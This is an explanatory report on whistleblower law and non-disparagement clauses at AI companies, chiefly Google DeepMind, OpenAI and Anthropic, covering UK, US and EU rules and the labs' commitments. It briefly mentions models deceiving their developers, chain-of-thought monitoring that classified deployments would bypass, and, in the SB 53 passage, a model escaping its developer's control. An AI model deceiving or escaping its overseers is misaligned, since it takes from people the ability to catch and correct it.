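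Section 202A was not yet in force in the summer of 2026. The consultation closed on 8 July, and the law firm CMS expected the measure to take effect in 2027 (*Discrimination and harassment changes*). It will not apply to agreements made before it takes effect, including the contracts DeepMind staff have already signed. It also will not cover criticism of a model or of a military contract. It does show that Parliament can override a non-disparagement clause directly.

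### A hidden test result

Suppose a former DeepMind researcher tells a newspaper, "The company hid a test result showing danger to the public." That statement alone may be too vague to count as information. Her case would be much stronger if she named the model and said that it gave usable help with making a pathogen in a test last March, and that managers removed the result from the published safety report.

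With those details, she can reasonably claim to be reporting a danger to health or safety and its deliberate concealment. She doesn't have to name a law that the company broke. A tribunal deciding whether she reasonably believed the disclosure was in the public interest could consider how many people the wrongdoing affected, how serious it was, whether it was deliberate and who was responsible, all of which favour her.

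The word "likely" could be a problem, because in *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a possible breach of a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal read it as meaning more probable than not. On that reading, a researcher who thinks a model has a one in a hundred chance of causing a disaster can't call the disaster likely. But the Act refers to people's health or safety being *endangered*, and people can be in danger even if they probably won't be hurt. If the model is already on sale, she can argue that the danger exists now. She would have a harder case if the company had not decided whether to release it.

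Because she went to a newspaper, she must also reasonably believe that her account is substantially true, and she must not have spoken for personal gain. She could lose the protection if she was paid for the interview. She has to meet one of the further conditions as well, the easiest of which is to have raised the matter inside DeepMind before she left.

The alternatives are less reliable. A fear of retaliation counts only if she fears it for reporting to the company or a prescribed person, and a ban on *public* criticism is weak evidence that she would be punished for such a report. She can rely on a likely cover-up only if no prescribed person handles such problems, and Google could reply that the Health and Safety Executive does. If both arguments fail, she could argue that a hidden danger of mass death is "exceptionally serious". The Act doesn't define "exceptionally serious", so a tribunal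 would have to decide.

Going public must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. Naming the model and describing the result might be reasonable, but publishing the instructions for the pathogen almost certainly would not be. A tribunal would consider what DeepMind had done about any earlier report and whether she had followed its procedure.

If she passes every test, section 43J prevents Google from using either the non-disparagement clause or her confidentiality agreement against that disclosure. If she fails any of them, both apply, and she has probably broken both. The "right to warn" signatories did not name anyone to judge whether internal routes had failed. UK law gives that judgment to a tribunal, but she cannot get a ruling before she takes the risk of speaking.

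### An immoral contract

Now suppose she says instead, "The company's lawful military contract is immoral." Many people would think this is in the public interest, but the information must also tend to show a listed failure. She accepts that the contract is lawful, which rules out crime and breach of a legal obligation, and immorality is not on the list.

Her sentence probably isn't a protected disclosure, so section 43J does not help her. Weapons do endanger people's health and safety, including people abroad, but her sentence is a moral judgment on a contract and gives no facts about a particular danger.

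A small change to the statement could alter the result. "In tests, the targeting system often mistook civilians for soldiers" gives information about a danger. A reasoned claim that the contract breaks international law might also qualify, even if a court later disagreed. But a disclosure does not qualify if making it is a crime, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes some disclosures about defence an offence. A tribunal must also consider whether the disclosure breached a duty of confidentiality that the company owed to someone else, such as the Pentagon.

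Much of Liguori's criticism resembled the moral objection. Her statement that consultants had warned Google about human rights violations comes closer to being protected because it conveys facts, but it would still have to pass the tests for disclosures to the press.

### What Google could have asked for

Google could sue for breach of contract over criticism that isn't a protected disclosure, even if the criticism is true. It could ask for damages, which compensate for a loss, or for an injunction, a court order not to repeat the criticism.

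The threat of damages looks weak, because Google would have to show that the researcher's opinion had cost it money, perhaps by losing it a customer. That would be very hard to prove when the opinion was about a contract that newspapers had already criticised for years. If a court found a breach but no loss, it would normally award a token sum.

An injunction is more serious, because a person who disobeys one can go to prison. English courts have long been willing to enforce a clear promise not to do something, but section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998 requires the courts to pay particular regard to freedom of expression. To get an injunction before trial, a company must normally show that it will probably win at trial.

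The closest well-known case is *ABC v Telegraph Media Group* (2018), in which the Court of Appeal temporarily stopped a newspaper from publishing allegations about the businessman Philip Green. Former employees had promised confidentiality in settlements, and the court gave weight to the independent legal advice and substantial payments they had received. A DeepMind recruit who signed a standard contract got a job in return, but apparently no separate payment for lifelong silence. Green's case also concerned confidential allegations rather than opinions about public facts. A court would therefore have good reason to treat Google's claim less favourably, though it might still enforce the promise.

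The researcher could argue that a lifelong ban on criticism is contrary to public policy, and that it is an unreasonable restraint of trade if her new job is to assess AI companies in public. Both arguments are plausible, but she would have to pay lawyers to test them. If she lost in the High Court, she would usually have to pay much of the company's legal costs too.

Google's assurance that it won't enforce the clause against former staff has some legal value too. Since *Central London Property Trust v High Trees House* (1947), English courts have often refused to let someone go back on a clear promise not to enforce a contractual right if the other side relied on that promise. A researcher who resigned and spoke out because of the assurance could use this defence. It would depend on whether the executive made a promise or only described past practice, which Radar Digital's wording allows.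 Even if it was a promise, Google could generally withdraw it for the future by giving reasonable notice. An amended contract would avoid these difficulties.

### OpenAI's exit papers in American law

A former OpenAI employee could have challenged the general release itself, because a contract normally requires each side to give something and OpenAI offered only units the employee had already earned. OpenAI would have answered that the Aestas agreement had always made those units conditional on a signed release. The employee's best reply would have been that the agreement described a waiver of legal claims and did not mention a promise not to criticise anyone.

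The result might have depended on which state's law applied. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a partnership to withhold money from former partners who had joined competitors, because they had agreed to that condition. The decision would have helped OpenAI if Delaware law governed the equity. California law would have helped the employee, because courts there can refuse to enforce a contract that is both imposed on the weaker party and very one-sided. An arbitrator in San Francisco would probably have decided the dispute in private.

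Several laws restricted how OpenAI could use the agreements, even if they were valid. Since 2011, SEC Rule 21F-17 has forbidden anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers relied on this rule in their complaint to the SEC.

OpenAI's release let people speak to government agencies but made them give up any reward for doing so. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy technology company, paid a $225,000 SEC penalty over separation agreements that did the same. The waiver of rewards was therefore a real legal problem for OpenAI. But Rule 21F-17 covers only communication with the SEC. It would protect someone who told the agency that OpenAI had misled investors about safety, but not if they repeated the claim on television.

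US labour law may offer stronger grounds for challenging these clauses. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that a Michigan hospital had broken the law merely by offering severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms to 11 employees it had put on leave. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without endorsing the Board's wider reasoning. The Board's majority changes with the presidency, and new majorities often reverse earlier rulings.

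This law protects employees acting together over pay and working conditions, but it does not cover supervisors or managers. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court allowed a television station to dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. A warning that ChatGPT is unsafe for the public is closer to those leaflets than to a complaint about overtime. OpenAI's non-disparagement paragraph also expressly preserved labour rights, although such a sentence doesn't always make an otherwise unlawful term lawful.

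California, where OpenAI is based, has stronger rules. Since 2022, its Government Code has barred employers from using a separation agreement to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. A non-disparagement clause must state this exception, and the employee must have at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would ordinarily have met that minimum.

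Labor Code section 1102.5 also protects California workers who report a violation of any law to the government or inside the company, but it does not cover reports to the press. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, calls the section the most important existing whistleblower law for employees of frontier AI companies.

An AI employee who wins a whistleblower claim still might not recover everything they lost. Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that existing whistleblower statutes do not expressly mention equity, though case law makes it likely that a court would let employees recover it. They cite self-reported figures that put engineers' median pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. They recommend that new laws name equity explicitly.

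### Why laws about illegality miss many AI risks

Legislators usually make conduct illegal after they have seen the harm it does. AI companies are building systems whose dangers nobody has yet seen, so an employee can find something alarming that no statute forbids. Ganz and Koch point out that nobody can report a violation if no law covers the conduct.

Hilton gives the example of a company that breaks its public commitment on safety testing. In 2024, section 1102.5 protected an engineer who reported this only if the engineer had reasonable cause to think that the company had broken a law. The broken commitment might have amounted to deceptive advertising, but the engineer would have needed a lawyer to work that out. Someone who reported a minor breach of a tax rule would have been much more clearly protected.

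The usual solution is to protect reports of danger directly. LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) recommended adopting the test used for US federal employees, which protects those who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". New York already uses similar wording for private employers. A report of an unfavourable result for a named model would meet this test, but a general fear that AI will end badly or a moral objection to a customer would not be specific enough.

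A danger test would make it harder for employers and employees to predict which disclosures the law protects. A judge can look up whether a company broke a rule, but must hear experts to decide whether a model is dangerous, and AI experts often disagree. That is a reason to define the danger carefully and to start with confidential reports to officials, but not a good reason to protect the tax report and leave out the one about the pathogen.

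Ganz and Koch warn that a company may argue that safety staff who report dangers are "merely doing their job" rather than blowing the whistle. They want the law to protect this kind of speech explicitly. The company's argument could matter in a dispute like the one over Korbak, who said that talking to METR was part of his work.

### What has changed since 2024

California has passed a law aimed at AI risk, the EU has extended its whistleblower rules to its AI Act, and the US Congress has a bill before it.

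| | California's SB 53 | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU whistleblower directive, extended to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Introduced in May 2025; not known to have become law | Extension applies from August 2026 |
| Whom it protects | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | People who work for AI companies | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants |
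| Reports it covers | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Who may receive them | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the company | Regulators, Congress, certain people inside the company | Company, authorities and, under conditions, the public |
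| Effect on a non-disparagement clause | Overrides it for covered reports | Would override it for covered reports | Overrides it for covered reports |
| Direct protection for London staff | Almost certainly none | Probably none | Generally none |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm must also occur in one of several listed ways, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Ganz and Koch criticise that list because it excludes dangers that nobody anticipated. The definition would probably also exclude harm from a chatbot that hurt people one at a time.

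Who counts as a covered employee is just as important. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities qualifies, but an engineer on another team who happens to see the results may not. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern.

SB 53's whistleblower section covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company, but not to newspapers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* therefore overstates the law when it describes SB 53 as prohibiting confidentiality agreements that would stop employees from speaking publicly. OpenAI's old non-disparagement clause could not lawfully block a covered report to the attorney general today, but SB 53 would not prevent the company from enforcing it against someone who gave an interview.

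SB 53 also makes some otherwise lawful risky conduct illegal, by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An engineer who reports that the company skipped tests it promised may now be reporting a breach of state law, and section 1102.5 protects such reports whatever the engineer's job. But the company still writes most of the framework, so an employee who thinks the promised tests are too weak has no breach to report.

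The federal bill would extend protection beyond California. AIWI supports the bill, pointing out that it would protect reports to supervisors as well as to regulators and Congress, and would stop companies from using arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep disputes out of court. If the Department of Labor did not decide a complaint within 180 days, the employee could take it to federal court. Employees could give trade secrets to oversight bodies but not to the public, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*.

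Hardly anyone expects Congress to go further than that. Even Ganz and Koch, who want much stronger protection, advise against including public disclosure in American bills, because it would be unprecedented in the US. The last promise in the "right to warn" letter, about going public once other routes had failed, therefore goes beyond what either SB 53 or the federal bill would require of US companies.

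European law is closer to the letter on this point. Under the directive, a person who has reported to the authorities can go public if the authorities take no appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months. A person can also go public at once if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. The directive still covers only breaches of the law, but the AI Act makes some risky conduct a breach, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

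Google's London staff cannot normally rely on any of these three measures if the company sues or punishes them under a UK contract. The UK left the EU before the deadline for member states to adopt the directive, and American employment laws generally do not apply outside the United States.

The foreign rules can still help them indirectly, because Part IVA covers reports about breaches of foreign as well as British law. A London researcher who reasonably believes that Google has ignored a duty under SB 53 or the EU's AI Act can therefore report it as a breach of a legal obligation, and section 43J will protect that report from the non-disparagement clause. But she would have to choose the recipient carefully, because the European Commission's AI Office, which has a channel for such reports, is not a prescribed person in the UK. Unless DeepMind's own procedure authorised her to use that channel,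 she would have to meet the same tests as if she had gone to a newspaper.

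## Which demands recur, and where do the two disputes differ?

The "right to warn" signatories, DeepMind's staff and critics of OpenAI's exit papers all wanted AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism and to release people who had already signed them. Their other demands overlap much less. Only the signatories asked for protection for people who reveal secrets as a last resort, and only DeepMind staff have asked for a right to refuse work on ethical grounds.

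In the table, the OpenAI column combines demands from former staff, the anonymous whistleblowers and members of Congress. The DeepMind column combines demands from the protest over the clause and from the union campaign. In the letter's column, "partly met" means at least one leading company has done some of what the signatories asked.

| Demand | OpenAI exit papers, 2024 | "Right to warn" letter, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2026 |
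|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using the clause | Made; met for standard exit papers | Made, for criticism about risk; partly met | Made; partly met (new recruits, after they leave) |
| Free people who already signed | Made; partly met (not mutual agreements) | Made; partly met | Made; partly met (an assurance to former staff) |
| Change the text instead of promising not to use it | Made, by senators, about other penalties for critics; partly met | Not raised | Made; not met for signed contracts |
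| Protect vested equity | Made; partly met | Made; partly met | Not raised |
| Anonymous channel | Not raised | Made; partly met | Not raised |
| No retaliation | Made, by senators; partly met | Made; partly met | Not raised separately |
| Public disclosure of secrets as a last resort | Not raised | Made; not met | Not raised |
| Refuse work on ethical grounds | Not raised | Not raised | Made; not met |

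The "right to warn" signatories would have accepted a firm promise not to enforce old clauses, but DeepMind's staff want Google to delete them, according to Radar Digital.

### Why the demands differ

People worried about safety often know something the public doesn't, such as a failed test, and need a safe way to report it. The letter's signatories therefore asked for an anonymous channel, and for protection if that channel failed. Liguori, by contrast, mostly objected to contracts that newspapers had already described. According to Ette Media, she argued that the greatest danger may come from AI that works exactly as designed. A channel for reporting faults is little use to someone who thinks the product shouldn't exist, or shouldn't go to a particular customer.

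The same difference explains the demand to be allowed to refuse work. Steinhorn reports that the union's organisers want to be able to withdraw from work on technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. By contrast, a safety researcher who thinks a model needs another month of testing usually wants to do more work on it rather than withdraw from it.

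Concerns about safety and military use partly overlap. Alex Turner, the DeepMind research scientist who drafted the counteroffer to the Pentagon, argued in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that classified use is also a safety problem. Developers try to catch deceptive behaviour by reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works. Google cannot read this on a network cut off from its own, and Turner expected that the military would not, by default, have people trained to do so. He was partly guessing about how the Pentagon would install the system.

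The disputes also differ in when people signed. OpenAI's employees signed one at a time as they left, within days, and promised to keep the terms secret. DeepMind's staff signed when they joined, and many still work together, so they can bargain as a group. They also have some leverage because, according to Steinhorn, keeping researchers is a major concern for DeepMind and the company has had no layoffs in years. That may be why they felt able to ask for a say over what they build, as well as the freedom to criticise it.

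Equity did not come up at DeepMind because Google staff receive publicly traded shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and can sell them once they vest, without waiting for a tender offer. Nobody has reported that the DeepMind clause threatens those shares. Breese reports that Liguori's worry was being sued by one of the world's most valuable companies.

### How much could the threat of a lawsuit deter someone?

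Kokotajlo estimated that he stood to lose roughly $1.7 million in equity. As OpenAI's documents were written, he was certain to lose it if he refused to sign. A former DeepMind researcher who criticises Google faces only a possible lawsuit. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 per cent chance that Google sues her, and that the case would cost her £500,000 in damages and legal fees.

Her expected loss is 1 per cent of £500,000, which is £5,000, or $6,500 at an assumed $1.30 to the pound. Kokotajlo's expected loss was about 260 times as large. Even if Google were certain to sue her, she would lose $650,000, less than half of what he stood to lose.

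This comparison understates her problem because averaging obscures how bad the rare outcome would be. Economists often assume that halving someone's wealth hurts equally whatever they started with. By Kokotajlo's estimate, refusing would have reduced his family's wealth from about $2 million to $300,000, equivalent to halving it 2.7 times. If the researcher has £600,000, including her home, a lawsuit would leave her with £100,000, or 2.6 halvings. She faces only a 1 per cent chance of this, so her average loss is 0.026 halvings. On this assumption, OpenAI's threat is still about 100 times as severe, but she would pay up to about £10,700 to be rid of the risk, roughly double its expected cost.

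Even a cost of £10,700 could silence many people, because the speaker bears the risk and usually earns nothing, while the public gets most of the benefit. Someone who feels as strongly as Liguori did will accept that cost, but someone with a useful, undramatic point about a safety report probably won't. The clause is therefore likely to suppress measured, expert criticism more than it suppresses angry resignations.

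The researcher also has to estimate the chance of a lawsuit. If she thinks it is 10 per cent instead of 1, her expected cost rises to £50,000, even if Google never intended to sue. Liguori, who was encouraging colleagues to speak, told Ette Media that there is a difference between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries". If she is right, some of them are keeping quiet when they don't need to.

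Research on non-competes supports this. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a survey of about 11,500 people in the American labour force and found that workers who had signed a non-compete were less likely to move to a competitor, even in states whose courts do not enforce such agreements. Many workers in those states said their non-compete was an important reason for turning down a competitor's offer, particularly if they thought a lawsuit was likely. The workers who signed may have differed from the others in ways the survey missed, and changing jobs is not the same as criticising an employer. But this is good evidence that a contract can affect behaviour even when a court would not enforce it, as the anonymous DeepMind employee quoted by Wilkins suspected.

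Large technology companies sometimes enforce non-disparagement clauses. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, signed one in a 2017 severance agreement. When her critical memoir *Careless People* came out in March 2025, Facebook's parent company Meta, which also develops AI models, obtained an emergency arbitration order requiring her to stop promoting it. The MP Louise Haigh later told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The case involved a different company and American arbitration rather than an English court, but a DeepMind researcher who has heard of it would be reasonable to treat the risk as more than theoretical.

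### What a revocable promise changes

Google's assurance that it does not enforce the clause against former staff should lower the risk. If it cut the chance of a lawsuit from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the researcher's expected cost would fall from £5,000 to £500.

But the clause lasts for life, and Google might withdraw its assurance in that time, perhaps under a new chief executive. If the chance of withdrawal were 3 per cent each year, the chance of the assurance lasting through a researcher's 30-year career would be 0.97^30, or about 40 per cent.

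The law might still protect what she had said while relying on the assurance, but after reasonable notice she would have to stop. That hardly matters to someone who wants to give a single interview. But unless the clause were deleted, someone who joined an institute that assesses AI companies could do her job only for as long as Google chose not to enforce it.

DeepMind staff have a particular reason to be wary of promises. Google's 2018 pledge on weapons lasted less than seven years. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner recalls that, according to Hassabis, the terms on which Google bought DeepMind in 2014 ruled out military or intelligence use of its technology. Turner concluded that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that a company can't quietly dissolve.

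Turner was writing about military AI, but the argument also applies to employment contracts. Google could reply that a statement of corporate principles is different from an assurance to its own staff, which a court might hold it to. That distinction is fair, but it would be less reassuring to an engineer who would have to pay for the court case.

### Do petitions and public critics show that the clause doesn't work?

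Google's staff spoke out several times in 2026. In February, Turner organised a petition asking Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to oppose any military deal that crossed certain limits. More than 250 DeepMind employees signed it, according to a summary on his blog, where he writes as turntrout. In March, 18 people from DeepMind signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. In April, the letter to Pichai gathered over 600 signatures. Washenko (2026) reports in *AI Company Employees Petition US Government For Regulation* that a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a petition for regulation in July.

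None of these actions clearly tests the clause, which forbids public criticism of the company. Turner marked the February petition as not public, though the New York Times later reported on it. The April letter asked Google's own chief executive to turn down a contract. The legal brief supported a competitor against the Pentagon. Someone can also ask a government to regulate AI without criticising their employer. The petitions show that many employees will sign a request alongside hundreds of others, but they don't show what those employees would say alone. It also isn't clear how many signatories worked in Britain, where the staff who found the clause are based.

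Turner's own criticism is better evidence, because his essays would almost certainly have breached the clause, as the press describes it, if he had signed it. After leaving on 9 June, he accused Google of breaking DeepMind's founding promise and wrote that Dean and Hassabis had stayed at the company despite a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean left in August, and Turner added a note welcoming this.

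There is no evidence that Turner's contract had a non-disparagement clause. He doesn't mention one in either essay, and he was based in San Francisco and offered to fly to London to discuss his counteroffer. If his contract had no such clause, his essays are an example of what DeepMind researchers say when they are free to speak, and his case can't be used to judge whether the clause deters people in London.

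During his campaign inside Google, Turner avoided journalists, even off the record, because he wanted to change the company from within and to treat people such as Dean fairly. He criticised the company publicly only after he had left. A London colleague with the same scruples would have kept quiet while employed, and then found that the contract forbade criticism afterwards. A lifelong clause does the most harm to people like this, who give their employer a chance to respond before they go public.

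Courtesy and loyalty can also keep critics quiet, regardless of their contracts. After leaving, Turner did not quote anyone's private words without permission, and he did not reproduce the February petition in full because he had told signatories it was not public.

Two other critics are equally hard to interpret because their contracts are not public. Turner reports that René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, also left over the Pentagon deal and said that management had "lost its moral compass". Kirsch published an essay called "Trust is not Governance" while still at DeepMind. Together with Liguori, who certainly knew about her clause, they show that the most determined people will speak. A better test would compare how often former staff who signed the clause and those who didn't criticise Google in public. Probably only Google has the contracts needed for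 this comparison, and it has not published one.

### Is DeepMind's clause the most restrictive?

Steinhorn writes that Liguori did some research on other frontier labs (companies building the most advanced AI models) and found none with such a restrictive clause. The article doesn't explain how Liguori checked. AI companies don't usually publish their employment contracts, so the claim is hard to verify fully, but some comparisons are possible.

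The claim is wrong about the past. Until May 2024, OpenAI's standard release also contained a lifelong non-disparagement promise, along with a secrecy requirement and the threat of losing vested equity. It was milder only in that employees received it when they left and could in principle refuse to sign. Nobody has reported that DeepMind's clause is secret or tied to equity.

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic had also routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that the company had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June, and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. These employment contracts are the closest known parallel to DeepMind's, because staff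 apparently agreed to the terms when they were hired. McCandlish did not say how long the terms lasted or how many people had signed.

Anthropic later put part of this into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. In the October 2024 version, it promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. It could still offer agreements with non-disparagement clauses, but those clauses could not stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clauses existed.

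This is much more permissive than the DeepMind clause, but it would not necessarily have helped Liguori. Her main complaint was that Google's technology helps armies, and Anthropic could argue that this is a moral objection and not a "safety concern". OpenAI's change in May 2024 covered criticism on any subject, not only safety, because it dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

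Liguori's claim may well be true of the terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used recently, but it is much less certain for the industry as a whole. Wynn-Williams's case shows that Meta has used severance terms strong enough to restrict a critic more than seven years after she left. Liguori's claim is also no longer true of DeepMind's newest contracts, if Google has removed the lifelong part as it says.

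### How far have the labs adopted the letter's principles?

OpenAI has published its full policy on raising concerns. Anthropic has published its main commitments in the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind had not published a policy as of January 2026. The table compares the three companies' public commitments with the letter's four principles. The Anthropic column relies on McCandlish's statement and the October 2024 policy.

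| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreements against risk-related criticism | Mostly adopted; mutual agreements remain | Mostly adopted for safety concerns | Partly adopted; new recruits are free after they leave |
| Anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | Partly adopted; anonymous line run by the company | Partly adopted; anonymous reports to a company officer | Internal channels; no published policy |
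| Open criticism, with trade secrets protected | Partly adopted; leavers can criticise, but media leaks are misconduct | Partly adopted; safety concerns only | No public commitment |
| No retaliation for revealing secrets after other routes fail | Not adopted | Not adopted | Not adopted |

The companies have moved furthest on the first principle, which is also the cheapest for them because it gives away no secrets.

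On the second demand, companies have introduced anonymous reporting, but none of the three has publicly promised that a report will also reach regulators and an independent expert body, as the signatories wanted. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, lets staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to its Responsible Scaling Officer, and provides for reports about that officer to go to the board.

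OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns internally, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company keeps such a promise. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive who was dismissed by OpenAI in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation in a case like this. An independent body that had received her concerns before the dismissal could at least have confirmed what they were and when she raised them.
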